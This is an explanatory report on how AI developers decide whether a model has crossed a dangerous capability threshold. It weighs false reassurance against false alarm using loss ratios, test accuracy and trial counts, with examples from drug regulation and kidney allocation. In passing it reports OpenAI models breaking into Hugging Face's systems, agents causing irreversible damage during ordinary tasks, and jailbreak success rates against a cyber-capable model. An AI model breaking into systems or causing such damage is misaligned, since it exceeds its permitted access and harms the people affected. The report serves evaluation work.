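# False reassurance and false alarm in AI capability threshold decisions

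## The decision and the two ways to get it wrong

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer or a government has decided in advance that a model needs stricter safeguards. Abilities such as helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research could contribute to harm on a very large scale. Before releasing a new model, a developer tests it and decides whether it has reached the threshold. The developer may judge the model to be below the threshold when it is above, which is a false reassurance, or treat it as above when it is below, which is a false alarm.

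### Thresholds and who sets them

The companies that build the models set most thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable, and 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to define such thresholds too (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which describe what they test for and how they will respond to the results. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

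*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that lawmakers have largely built on these documents. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but developers still set the thresholds themselves. The EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

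A capability threshold follows if-then reasoning. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they are not. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends this as a way to prepare costly safeguards early without slowing harmless technology. Thresholds can also limit the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or limit risk itself, which is hard to apply because nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Capability thresholds fall between these two, which helps explain why they are the most common kind for cyber risk in the survey in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

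The wording of capability thresholds leaves a good deal open. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The Frontier Model Forum leaves each developer to judge, for now, how much help is significant, and lists the amount of evidence needed to establish a crossing among its open questions. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will determine whether a system has crossed the threshold.

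### From test scores to a verdict

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one way to get from tests to a decision. A model first takes automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. The tests measure proxies for that capability, such as knowing how to troubleshoot a laboratory process. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it.

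The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive". This may involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, an assessment by an outside organisation, or a study in a working laboratory. To reach a finding, the panel weighs all the evidence together, including how sound the tests were. It then recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

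A threshold verdict is an interpretation of scores and can differ from what they suggest. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for this with "alert thresholds", which give early warning that a model may soon reach a critical level. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a model that crossed the alert threshold for a first level of "cyber uplift", meaning added help to attackers, but was assessed as below the level itself. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

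A model below every threshold can be developed and released without the extra safeguards. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the "High" level needs them before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. These safeguards include filters on requests, limits on who may use the model, and protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

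OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole sequence in the late summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, which is roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no person guiding the work. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of its expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored and reported delays to research, though part of the slowdown resulted from a separate incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

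In later tests, Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. The company released it two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The Critical finding changed the timing and terms of the release.

### The four outcomes

The decision is whether to restrict a model or clear it. Restricting a model means applying the safeguards that the threshold calls for, which may include holding it back. Clearing it means going ahead without those safeguards.

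| Decision | Model above the threshold (dangerous) | Model below the threshold (not dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Warranted restriction | False alarm |
| Clear | False reassurance | Warranted clearance |

The cells sort decisions by whether they fit the facts, so a careful decision can still be wrong. Given the same evidence, a developer who requires less proof before imposing restrictions will make fewer false reassurances and more false alarms. Better tests can reduce both errors. How much proof to require depends on the loss ratio, which is the loss from a false reassurance divided by the loss from a false alarm.

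The table takes the threshold as given, but the threshold may be in the wrong place. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. It cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But a trial in which 153 participants did laboratory work found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether they completed several stages of it. Two developers could therefore agree on what a model can do and still reach opposite verdicts, if one set the threshold at written protocols and the other at finished laboratory work.

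### Three levels of error

"False positive" can refer to a mistake in any of three kinds of decision. A grader marks one test answer right or wrong. A panel decides whether the model as a whole has reached a capability threshold. A filter passes or stops one request once the model is in use.

Suppose a developer gives a model 200 questions about rescuing failed laboratory procedures, with an indicative threshold of 120 correct answers. The graders mark 150 answers correct, but nine of those sound expert and would ruin the experiment if followed. The true score is 141, which is still well above 120, so the grading errors make no difference. A deep dive then shows that novices with the model succeed at safe tasks, comparable in difficulty to weapons work, where novices without it fail. The panel rightly concludes that the model is above the threshold, and the developer adds a filter for biology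 requests. A week later, the filter blocks a student's question about how yoghurt cultures survive freezing. This blocked benign request is a nuisance and a fault in the filter, but it is no evidence against the panel's verdict.

Suppose instead that the graders had credited the model with 124 answers, of which the same nine were wrong. The true score is 115, and the grading mistakes have pushed the model's score over the threshold. A deep dive might still catch the error. If the panel skips it and restricts a model that lacks the capability, the result is a false alarm. Even then, the filter may correctly stop the person who asks outright for help with a weapon.

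Astra's published figures show why errors in the verdict should be considered separately from errors in the safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model's own refusals, one of several layers of protection, even though the verdict had correctly called for safeguards. OpenAI also warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

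### When the grader knows less than the model

Grading errors that lean in the same direction don't cancel out the way random ones tend to, and they become likely once a model knows more than its graders. Models have reached that point in some fields. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had surpassed experts on a range of biology and chemistry tests and outperformed them at some kinds of troubleshooting.

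A grader in this position can check whether an answer matches the answer key or their own beliefs, and can judge how competent it sounds. If the model uses a sound method that the key's writers did not think of, the grader marks it wrong. The score then understates the model's ability, which pushes the decision towards false reassurance. The grader may also credit a fluent answer with a fatal flaw that only a better expert would catch, so that the score overstates the model's ability and pushes the decision towards a false alarm. Both errors can occur in the same test, and the total score does not show which had the larger effect. Extra graders with the same training will share the same blind spots.

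This difficulty is smaller when testers can try the answer out. When Astra attacked a browser, its code either ran commands on the host machine or failed to, so nobody had to judge whether it looked plausible. A score can still mislead for other reasons. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned about contamination (the chance that the test material was in the model's training data), so it built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. In biology, trying the answer out requires laboratory work. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive trial of that kind and found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

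### Ruling in and ruling out

An evaluator rules a capability in by showing that the model has it, and rules it out by showing that the model lacks it. An evaluator who fails to show one of these has not established the other.

Karnofsky explains the difference by how hard the test is. An easy test can check for something that the dangerous capability requires. A model that cannot answer basic questions about pathogens will not coach an amateur through producing one, so a poor result is good evidence that the capability is absent. A good result shows little, because answering questions is far from reliable coaching. At the other extreme is what Karnofsky calls a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run, however difficult and expensive. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through every step of a safe task that is as hard as making a weapon.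 Success would not prove that the model is dangerous, because a controlled test differs from the real world, but Karnofsky advises developers to assume a strong possibility of danger at that point and act on it.

Many current models fall between these extremes, in what Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity." Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high.

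The evidence needed also depends on the claim. One working attack is enough to show that a model can write an attack. Showing that it can do so against "many" hardened systems requires many attacks, and showing that it significantly helps novices requires comparing people with and without the model. Ruling out a capability is further complicated because a model's failure may reflect the testers' limited effort, and better prompting or tools may later reveal that the model can do more. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

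A developer that can neither rule a capability in nor rule it out must still choose between clearing the model, which risks falsely reassuring the public, and restricting it, which risks a false alarm. In August OpenAI tightened controls on Astra before it had a verdict, a practice known as precautionary activation. OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability, and that statement would have been just as true if Astra had later turned out to be below that level.

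### How each error comes to light

After a false reassurance, the model goes into use with its dangerous ability intact, and the mistake may come to light only when somebody uses that ability to do harm. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that, where a company hosts a model and can withdraw it, small-scale misuse will probably happen and attract notice before large-scale misuse occurs. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which vary in scale. It is less comforting for a biological weapon, whose first successful use might be the catastrophe, and it does not apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw it. The mistake can also stay hidden indefinitely if nobody exploits the ability, or if investigators never connect an attack with the model.

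A false alarm is harder to detect than false reassurance. If a developer restricts a model and no attack follows, the safeguards may have stopped one, or there may have been nothing to stop. Unrestricted use might have shown whether the restriction was warranted, but it never took place. By contrast, each month that a cleared model is widely used without serious harm counts a little in its favour.

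A developer could look for its false alarms by running a laboratory trial after the decision, or by watching what happens when a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. But the trial is slow, and attention has usually moved to a newer model by the time it ends. The developer also can't count on a rival releasing such a model.

The burden of a restriction, on the other hand, shows up quickly. OpenAI could measure its monitoring overhead within weeks, and users notice when a filter stops their work. But a warranted restriction produces the same overhead and complaints, so neither can show that the verdict was wrong. A list of known mistakes will therefore leave out some false reassurances and probably a larger share of the false alarms.

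## How costs set the probability at which to act

A developer may never learn which of its verdicts were wrong, so it has to weigh false reassurance against false alarm before it decides. The usual method is to multiply the loss from each error by the probability of making it, then take the action with the smaller expected loss. This requires only the probability that the model is above the threshold and the ratio of the two losses.

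### Deriving the break-even probability

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence so far, that a model is above the capability threshold. Clearing the model is an error only if it is above, so clearing has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a false reassurance. Restricting the model is an error only if it is below, so restricting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_alarm, where C_alarm is the cost of a false alarm. Restricting costs less on average when

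p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_alarm

Dividing both sides by C_alarm leaves the loss ratio, L, on the left:

p × L > 1 − p

Adding p to both sides gives p × (1 + L) > 1, and so

p > 1/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If the two errors cost the same, L is 1, and the developer should restrict any model that is more likely than not to be dangerous. At L = 9 the break-even probability is 10%, and at L = 99 it is 1%.

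The formula also applies outside AI. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, derive it for factories deciding whether to approve a production process. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to releasing AI models and states it in terms of odds. In that form, a developer should deploy a model only if the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety is at most 1/L.

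The losses from the two errors need not be in money, but both must be in the same unit. The National Academies' *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education* (2005) gives an example in years of life. Catching a slow-growing cancer early gains a patient half a year, and a false positive loses the patient 0.05 years. The loss ratio is 10, so doctors should act once the probability of cancer passes about 9%.

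A doctor who treats a patient with a 9% chance of disease is treating someone who is probably healthy. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Likewise, a developer can have good reason to restrict a model it believes is probably safe.

### What to count as the cost of an error

C_miss is how much worse it is to clear a dangerous model than to restrict it. This can be much less than the total harm the model does. C_alarm is how much worse it is to restrict a safe model than to clear it. Each comparison holds the model's abilities fixed, because the developer's decision does not change them. Any loss that would occur under both decisions cancels out. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, made the general point that knowing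 the ratios of such differences is enough to choose between two actions.

Suppose a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm if cleared. The safeguards cost 10 units to run and prevent 80% of the harm, so restricting the dangerous model still costs 210 units. The cost of a false reassurance is then 790 units, and the cost of a false alarm is 10. The loss ratio is 79 and the break-even probability is 1.25%. A developer who used the full 1,000 units as the cost of a false reassurance would put the loss ratio at 100 and start restricting at about 1%, slightly too early.

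The gap grows as the safeguards get worse. If they prevented only 20% of the harm, the loss ratio would fall to 19 and the break-even probability would rise to 5%. If they prevented none, restricting the model would be worse than clearing it, whatever its capabilities. The loss ratio therefore depends on both the model and its safeguards. Where the potential harm is large and the safeguards are weak, the developer may do better to look for a stronger restriction than to wait for stronger evidence.

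Another mistake is to measure costs from inconsistent baselines. Elkan criticises a widely used set of figures for bank loans, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing a good customer, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan argues that both refusals should carry the same figure, because refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the customer is. This is right as accounting, but the original figures still lead to the right decision. They imply that the bank should refuse anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of defaulting, and the cutoff is the same if a repaid loan counts as a gain of 1, a default as a loss of 5, and any refusal as 0.

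The bank sets the wrong threshold if it mixes the two methods and counts the lost profit both as a cost of refusing and as a gain from lending. It would then lend to people with up to a 29% chance of defaulting. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it counts the revenue from a model both as a benefit of release and as a cost of delay.

### One test and two loss ratios

Suppose 2% of models like the one under review are dangerous, and the test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The 2% is the prior, the probability that this model is dangerous before the test result comes in.

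Out of 1,000 such models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The test flags 16 of the dangerous models and 98 of the safe ones, 114 in all. A flagged model therefore has a 16 in 114 chance of being dangerous, or about 14%. Of the 886 models the test does not flag, four are dangerous, or about 0.45%.

At a loss ratio of 100, the break-even probability is about 1%. The developer should restrict a model after a positive result, since the 14% probability that it is unsafe is well above 1%, and clear it after a negative one. But 98 of the 114 restricted models are safe, so about 86% of the alarms are false.

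Despite this seemingly poor record, following the test results costs less than clearing every model or restricting every model. Take the cost of one false alarm as the unit. Following the test results costs 98 units for the false alarms and 400 for the four false reassurances, a total of 498. Clearing all 1,000 models would cost 2,000 units, and restricting them all would cost 980. Since the 2% prior is already above the break-even probability, a developer with no test should restrict every model. The test lets the developer clear 886 of them. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a developer is too cautious, since it is to be expected when danger is rare and missing it costs much more than a false alarm.

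If the loss ratio is instead 1,000, the break-even probability falls to about 0.1%. A negative result still leaves a 0.45% chance of danger, so the developer should restrict the model after either result. Following the results would produce a loss of 4,098 units, against 980 for restricting everything. The test is as accurate as before, but it has no decision value because neither result would change what the developer does. Running it anyway and announcing a pass would reassure the public even though, at the developer's own loss ratio, the model should still be restricted.

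To be useful again at this loss ratio, the test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models while still flagging only 10% of safe ones. The next section covers how many trials a developer needs before a negative result can provide evidence that strong.

The same arithmetic shows that a rough estimate of the loss ratio can be enough. With this prior and this test, the developer should follow the test result at any loss ratio between about 6 and 220. Below 6, the developer should clear the model even after a positive result. So two people who think a false reassurance is 20 times and 200 times as bad as a false alarm can agree on what to do after each result. Someone who puts the ratio at 1,000 would disagree with them after a negative result, because above 220 the developer should not clear the model even then.

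### Moving the cutoff and improving the test

Most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff at which a model is flagged. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates that choice from the quality of the test. Dangerous models tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their average scores in standard deviations, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the test tells them apart. Lowering the cutoff catches more dangerous models but also flags more safe ones. Plotting the share of dangerous models caught against the share of safe models flagged, for every possible cutoff, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the cutoff moves the developer along this curve, while a better test has a higher curve.

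Costs and the prior determine the best point on the curve. Each score has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among dangerous models than among safe ones. The developer should restrict the model when this ratio is greater than 1/(L × prior odds), an expression that Kaur also derives. With a 2% prior, the odds are 1 to 49, so the cutoff is a likelihood ratio of 0.49 when L is 100 and 0.049 when L is 1,000.

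The table extends the example, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The original test then has a d′ of about 2.1, and the better test has a d′ of 3. Costs are totals for 1,000 models, counting one false alarm as 1.

| Policy | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Cost at L = 100 | Cost at L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear every model | 0% | 0% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
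| Restrict every model | 100% | 100% | 980 | 980 |
| Original test, original cutoff | 80% | 10% | 498 | 4,098 |
| Original test, lower cutoff | 92% | 23% | about 390 | about 1,850 |
| Original test, very low cutoff | 99% | 64% | about 640 | about 760 |
| Better test, moderate cutoff | 95% | 9% | about 190 | about 1,090 |
| Better test, low cutoff | 99% | 31% | about 320 | about 430 |

At L = 1,000, the original test has some value if the developer can see the scores and not just a pass or fail. With a very low cutoff, the developer can clear about a third of the safe models and do better than by restricting everything. This result depends heavily on the assumed bell curves. The developer needs to know how low dangerous models can score, and there are few confirmed dangerous models to learn that from.

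A study of kidney transplants shows the same distinction in real data. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) examines when to offer a donated kidney outside the normal waiting-list order because following that order would probably waste it. The study treats wasting a kidney as twice as bad as needlessly bypassing the list, a loss ratio of 2. Among kidneys with better quality scores, its best predictor identified 3,300 of 4,944 hard-to-place kidneys and wrongly diverted 1,870 of 13,612 others. A predictor based on only the standard quality score found 485 fewer of the hard-to-place kidneys and wrongly diverted 1,111 more of the others. The better predictor reduced both errors, whereas changing the loss ratio would have reduced one and increased the other.

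For AI tests, this means a high rate of successful attacks is not enough to make a test good. Kaur compares two hypothetical attack campaigns, each of which draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models. If the campaign succeeds against only 10% of acceptable models, its failure is strong evidence of safety and cuts the odds of danger to one ninth. If it also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds only to two thirds.

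The cutoff also has to allow for chance in the score. Jiang and Yang note that when a product's true quality sits exactly at the pass mark, an estimate from a large sample has about a 50% chance of passing it. They therefore add a safety margin that grows with the loss ratio and the uncertainty of the estimate. On a 200-question test with an indicative threshold of 120 correct answers and a loss ratio of 100, a developer using their method would clear a model only if it scored at least about 16 points below the threshold. The margin accounts only for chance in which questions the testers asked, not for whether those questions measure the dangerous capability.

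### Setting error rates from costs in drug trials

Drug regulation offers a full calculation of this kind. By convention, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the chance that would minimise expected harm to patients. They arrived at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which has no good treatment, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly. By that standard, the conventional figure is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

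An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), rates the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using deaths and years lived with disability in the United States in 2010. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The paper sets the harm from a useless drug's side effects at 0.07 for every disease. It also counts harm during the trial, since some patients take a drug that does not work and each extra participant delays an effective drug for everyone else. Starting from a 50% chance that the drug works, it then calculates the trial size and cutoff with the lowest expected harm for 25 leading causes of death.

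Approving a drug is like clearing a model, so a wrongly approved drug corresponds to a false reassurance. For pancreatic cancer, the loss is 0.07 for approving a drug that doesn't work and 0.71 for rejecting one that does. The loss ratio is therefore about 0.1, meaning a wrong rejection is about ten times as bad as a wrong approval. At that ratio, the regulator should approve a drug unless its results make it more than about 91% likely to be ineffective. This threshold differs from the 27.9% in the 2015 version, which is the share of ineffective drugs that would pass the best trial.

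Costs explain only part of the contrast between the two cancers. If the errors were equally costly, the best cutoff would lie halfway between the average result for a useless drug and that for an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, the cost ratio lowers the cutoff from about 1.4 standard deviations above the useless drug's average to about 0.6. For prostate cancer, costs barely change the cutoff, which is strict mainly because the optimal trial is larger, with 2,414 patients in each arm against 1,027. A larger trial separates effective drugs from useless ones more clearly. Both trials have about a 98% chance of detecting an effective drug.

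The results are sensitive to the prior. If a pancreatic cancer drug's initial chance of working were 60% instead of 50%, the optimal rate of approving ineffective drugs would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. The calculation also depended on national statistics about the harm each disease does. Nobody has comparable figures for AI models, so a developer who copied the method would have to use estimates of harm that are much less certain than those for cancer.

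### When nobody can defend a prior

No one knows what share of new models will cross a given threshold, and each new model differs from those before it. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA treats the prior as information available before the study. This description is more useful than "subjective", which is what critics call methods that use priors. A developer usually has some of this information: how earlier models scored, how fast scores have been rising, and what rival models can do.

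Such information may support only a range rather than a single number, but a range is often enough. With the original test and a loss ratio of 100, a developer should restrict after a positive result and clear after a negative one for any prior between about 0.12% and 4.3%, so people whose priors differ within that range should still make the same decision. Pollack and colleagues use this idea in their kidney system, which applies a simple rule only when the whole range of uncertainty lies on one side of the break-even point. The rule resolved 93.5% of cases, and the system refers the rest for further review. AI developers also have this third option, which a later section covers.

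If the range is too wide to settle the decision, a developer can use Neyman-Pearson testing, which needs no prior. The tester caps the rate of one error and then makes the rate of the other as low as possible. The FDA's 2.5% convention is such a cap. A cap is attractive to a regulator because it is easy to announce in advance and to check.

It is hard to choose which error to cap and at what level. The original test wrongly flags some safe models and misses some dangerous ones, and capping either share at 5% leaves the other at about 32%. A tester who follows the scientific habit of guarding first against false positives will therefore tolerate many false reassurances, perhaps unintentionally.

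A developer who adopts a cap also implicitly takes a position on costs, even if the aim was to avoid arguing about them. Given a 2% prior, the 5% cap on false flags is optimal only at a loss ratio of about 14, and the 5% cap on misses only at about 170. Montazerhodjat and Lo work backwards from the FDA's convention in the same way. They find that a trial with a 2.5% cap and a 90% chance of recognising an effective drug would be optimal for a mild disease, with a severity of 0.02, that affects about 17,500 people.

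Minimax regret also needs no prior, but it does use costs. Regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best one for the actual state of affairs, which is how the costs of the two errors are already defined here. The developer picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. At L = 100, following the original test's results has an expected regret of 20 units if the model is dangerous, because the test misses a fifth of dangerous models. Clearing a dangerous model without a test has a regret of 100. Restricting every model has a regret of at most 1, so under this rule the developer restricts every model and ignores the test. The same holds at any loss ratio above 5.

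A developer who can adjust the cutoff and uses minimax regret would choose one that catches about 99% of dangerous models and flags about 64% of safe ones. The same cutoff would minimise expected cost if about 17% of models were dangerous. Jeffrey describes the general result behind this, which is due to the statistician Abraham Wald. Under mild conditions, a minimax policy also minimises expected cost for the least favourable prior.

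Jeffrey objects that such a policy treats nature as an opponent who knows what we fear and arranges the world accordingly. Attackers do look for a model's weak points, so assuming an opponent is plausible when judging how people will misuse a dangerous model. But attackers do not determine whether a new model is dangerous in the first place. Jeffrey grants that extreme caution is sometimes right but says we lack an account of when. For capability thresholds, minimax regret makes most sense when a model is so unlike its predecessors that their results are no guide. When earlier results do show that danger is unlikely, minimax regret makes no use of that information.

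### Who decides how much evidence is enough

All these methods require someone to judge how bad each error would be, and philosophers of science have long argued about whether that should be the scientist. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it must be. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore have decided that the evidence was strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before the first atomic explosion, and why they thought it was high enough.

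Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence. *Inductive risk and values in science* (Douglas, 2000) extended the argument from the final conclusion to the work that leads up to it, using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in animals. *Inductive Risk*, a review of the debate, explains that toxicologists trade false positives against false negatives when they choose a level of statistical significance. AI evaluators face similar trade-offs well before the verdict, for instance when they decide how generously to grade borderline answers.

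Jeffrey drew the opposite conclusion from Rudner's argument. If accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be, he argued, scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, because people use the same hypothesis for different decisions, and a mistake is more serious in some than in others. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus may be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will be wrong for one of these uses. The scientist should instead report the probability that the batch is safe and let the vet and the doctor each decide whether to use it.

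Jeffrey's view has a strong case when applied to AI thresholds. One developer may want to offer a model through its own servers, where it can cut off access, while another may want to publish similar weights for anyone to download. The same evidence about capability could justify clearing the first release but not the second. Reporting only that a model is "below the threshold" hides that difference.

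Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that to report a probability of 2% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 2%, which brings the value judgment back in. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that the difficulties with a purely probabilistic picture of science might be fatal to it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, later revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that practical constraints on how they report their findings force them to make such judgments. This argument fits AI evaluation well, because a panel that can't state a defensible probability will summarise its evidence in words such as "significant" or "unlikely," and somebody has to decide when those words apply.

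Evaluators can't avoid all value judgments, but they can make the largest one visible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of AI companies attach a level of assurance to their conclusions. Readers would then know how deeply the auditors had looked, but not how likely the model was to be dangerous. Kaur goes further and asks developers to publish the loss ratio and prior odds behind their evidence threshold, which would let readers rework the decision themselves. In the example above, a developer with a loss ratio of 100 would clear a model that still had a 0.45% chance of being dangerous after a negative result. A government that put the ratio at 1,000 could accept every number in the developer's evaluation and still insist on restrictions.

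## What a negative test result can support

A negative result is evidence of safety only if the test would probably have exposed a dangerous capability. A test that would usually miss the capability provides little reassurance, however many questions the testers ask. Kaur uses this idea to calculate how many trials a developer needs, starting from the loss ratio.

### From a loss ratio to a number of trials

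Kaur considers a test of n prompts in which the model never gives a harmful answer, and compares two hypotheses about the model's harm rate, which is the share of such prompts it answers harmfully. One hypothesis is that the rate is an elevated value, p, and the other is that it is half of p, which Kaur treats as acceptable.

If the prompts are independent, a model with the elevated rate gets through all of them cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n, and a model with the acceptable rate does so with probability (1 − p/2)^n. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

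Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of danger by Λ gives the odds after the test. A Λ near 1 leaves the odds almost where they were, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence of safety. The developer should clear the model only if Λ is no larger than the cutoff given earlier, which Kaur calls τ:

τ = 1/(L × prior odds)

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01, and a clean result has to cut the odds of danger a hundredfold. The table shows how many clean trials this takes at three harm rates. It also includes the formula's results for the 2% prior from the earlier example.

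| Loss ratio and prior | Λ must be at most | Trials if p is 1 in 100 | Trials if p is 1 in 1,000 | Trials if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 100, even odds (Kaur) | 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| L = 100, 2% prior | 0.49 | 142 | 1,426 | 14,266 |
| L = 1,000, 2% prior | 0.049 | 599 | 6,028 | 60,315 |

The number of trials required depends much more on how rare the harm is than on how cautious the developer is. A tenfold increase in the loss ratio adds a fixed number of trials, about 457 when p is 1 in 100, while making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the total by ten. Kaur calculates that with a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of danger once p falls below about 1.4 in 100,000.

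The figures also depend on setting the acceptable rate at half of p. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts is hard to distinguish from one that does so once in 200. If an acceptable model would never give a harmful answer, the developer with L = 100 and even odds needs about half as many trials: 459, 4,603 and 46,050.

### What 520 clean prompts show

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates how likely models with different rates of harmful answers are to complete all 520 without giving one. The chance is 0.5% for a model with a rate of 1 in 100, 59.4% at 1 in 1,000, and 94.9% at 1 in 10,000. If a developer initially thinks a model is equally likely to have one of these rates or half that rate, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7% for 1 in 100, 44% for 1 in 1,000, and 49% for 1 in 10,000,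 so the test provides almost no information at the lowest of the three rates.

The clean result supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the model answers fewer than 0.57% of such prompts harmfully, or about 1 in 174. Kaur would like developers to publish that bound instead of saying only that they saw no harmful outputs.

The bound assumes that the 520 prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many variants of the same template. If each template has 25 variants and the correlation between answers within a template is only 0.1, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 150 independent ones.

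A test with very few trials can miss even common behaviour. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of AI agents that do irreversible damage while carrying out ordinary tasks, the most capable model did damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task and completed the task properly in the other 27. According to the study, an auditor who ran the task once would have missed the problem 84% of the time. At that rate, the auditor would need 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The true rate could be as low as 5.3%, in which case the auditor would need more than 50 runs.

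### Deciding in advance what a negative result must rule out

Kaur's method needs a prior. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) avoids this by capping the chance of false reassurance, as in Neyman-Pearson testing. The evaluator names a dangerous success rate, assumes the model reaches it, and clears the model only if the chance of seeing so few successes would then be below the cap. For a dangerous rate of 1 in 100 and a 5% cap, this takes 299 trials without a success, or 473 trials with one success.

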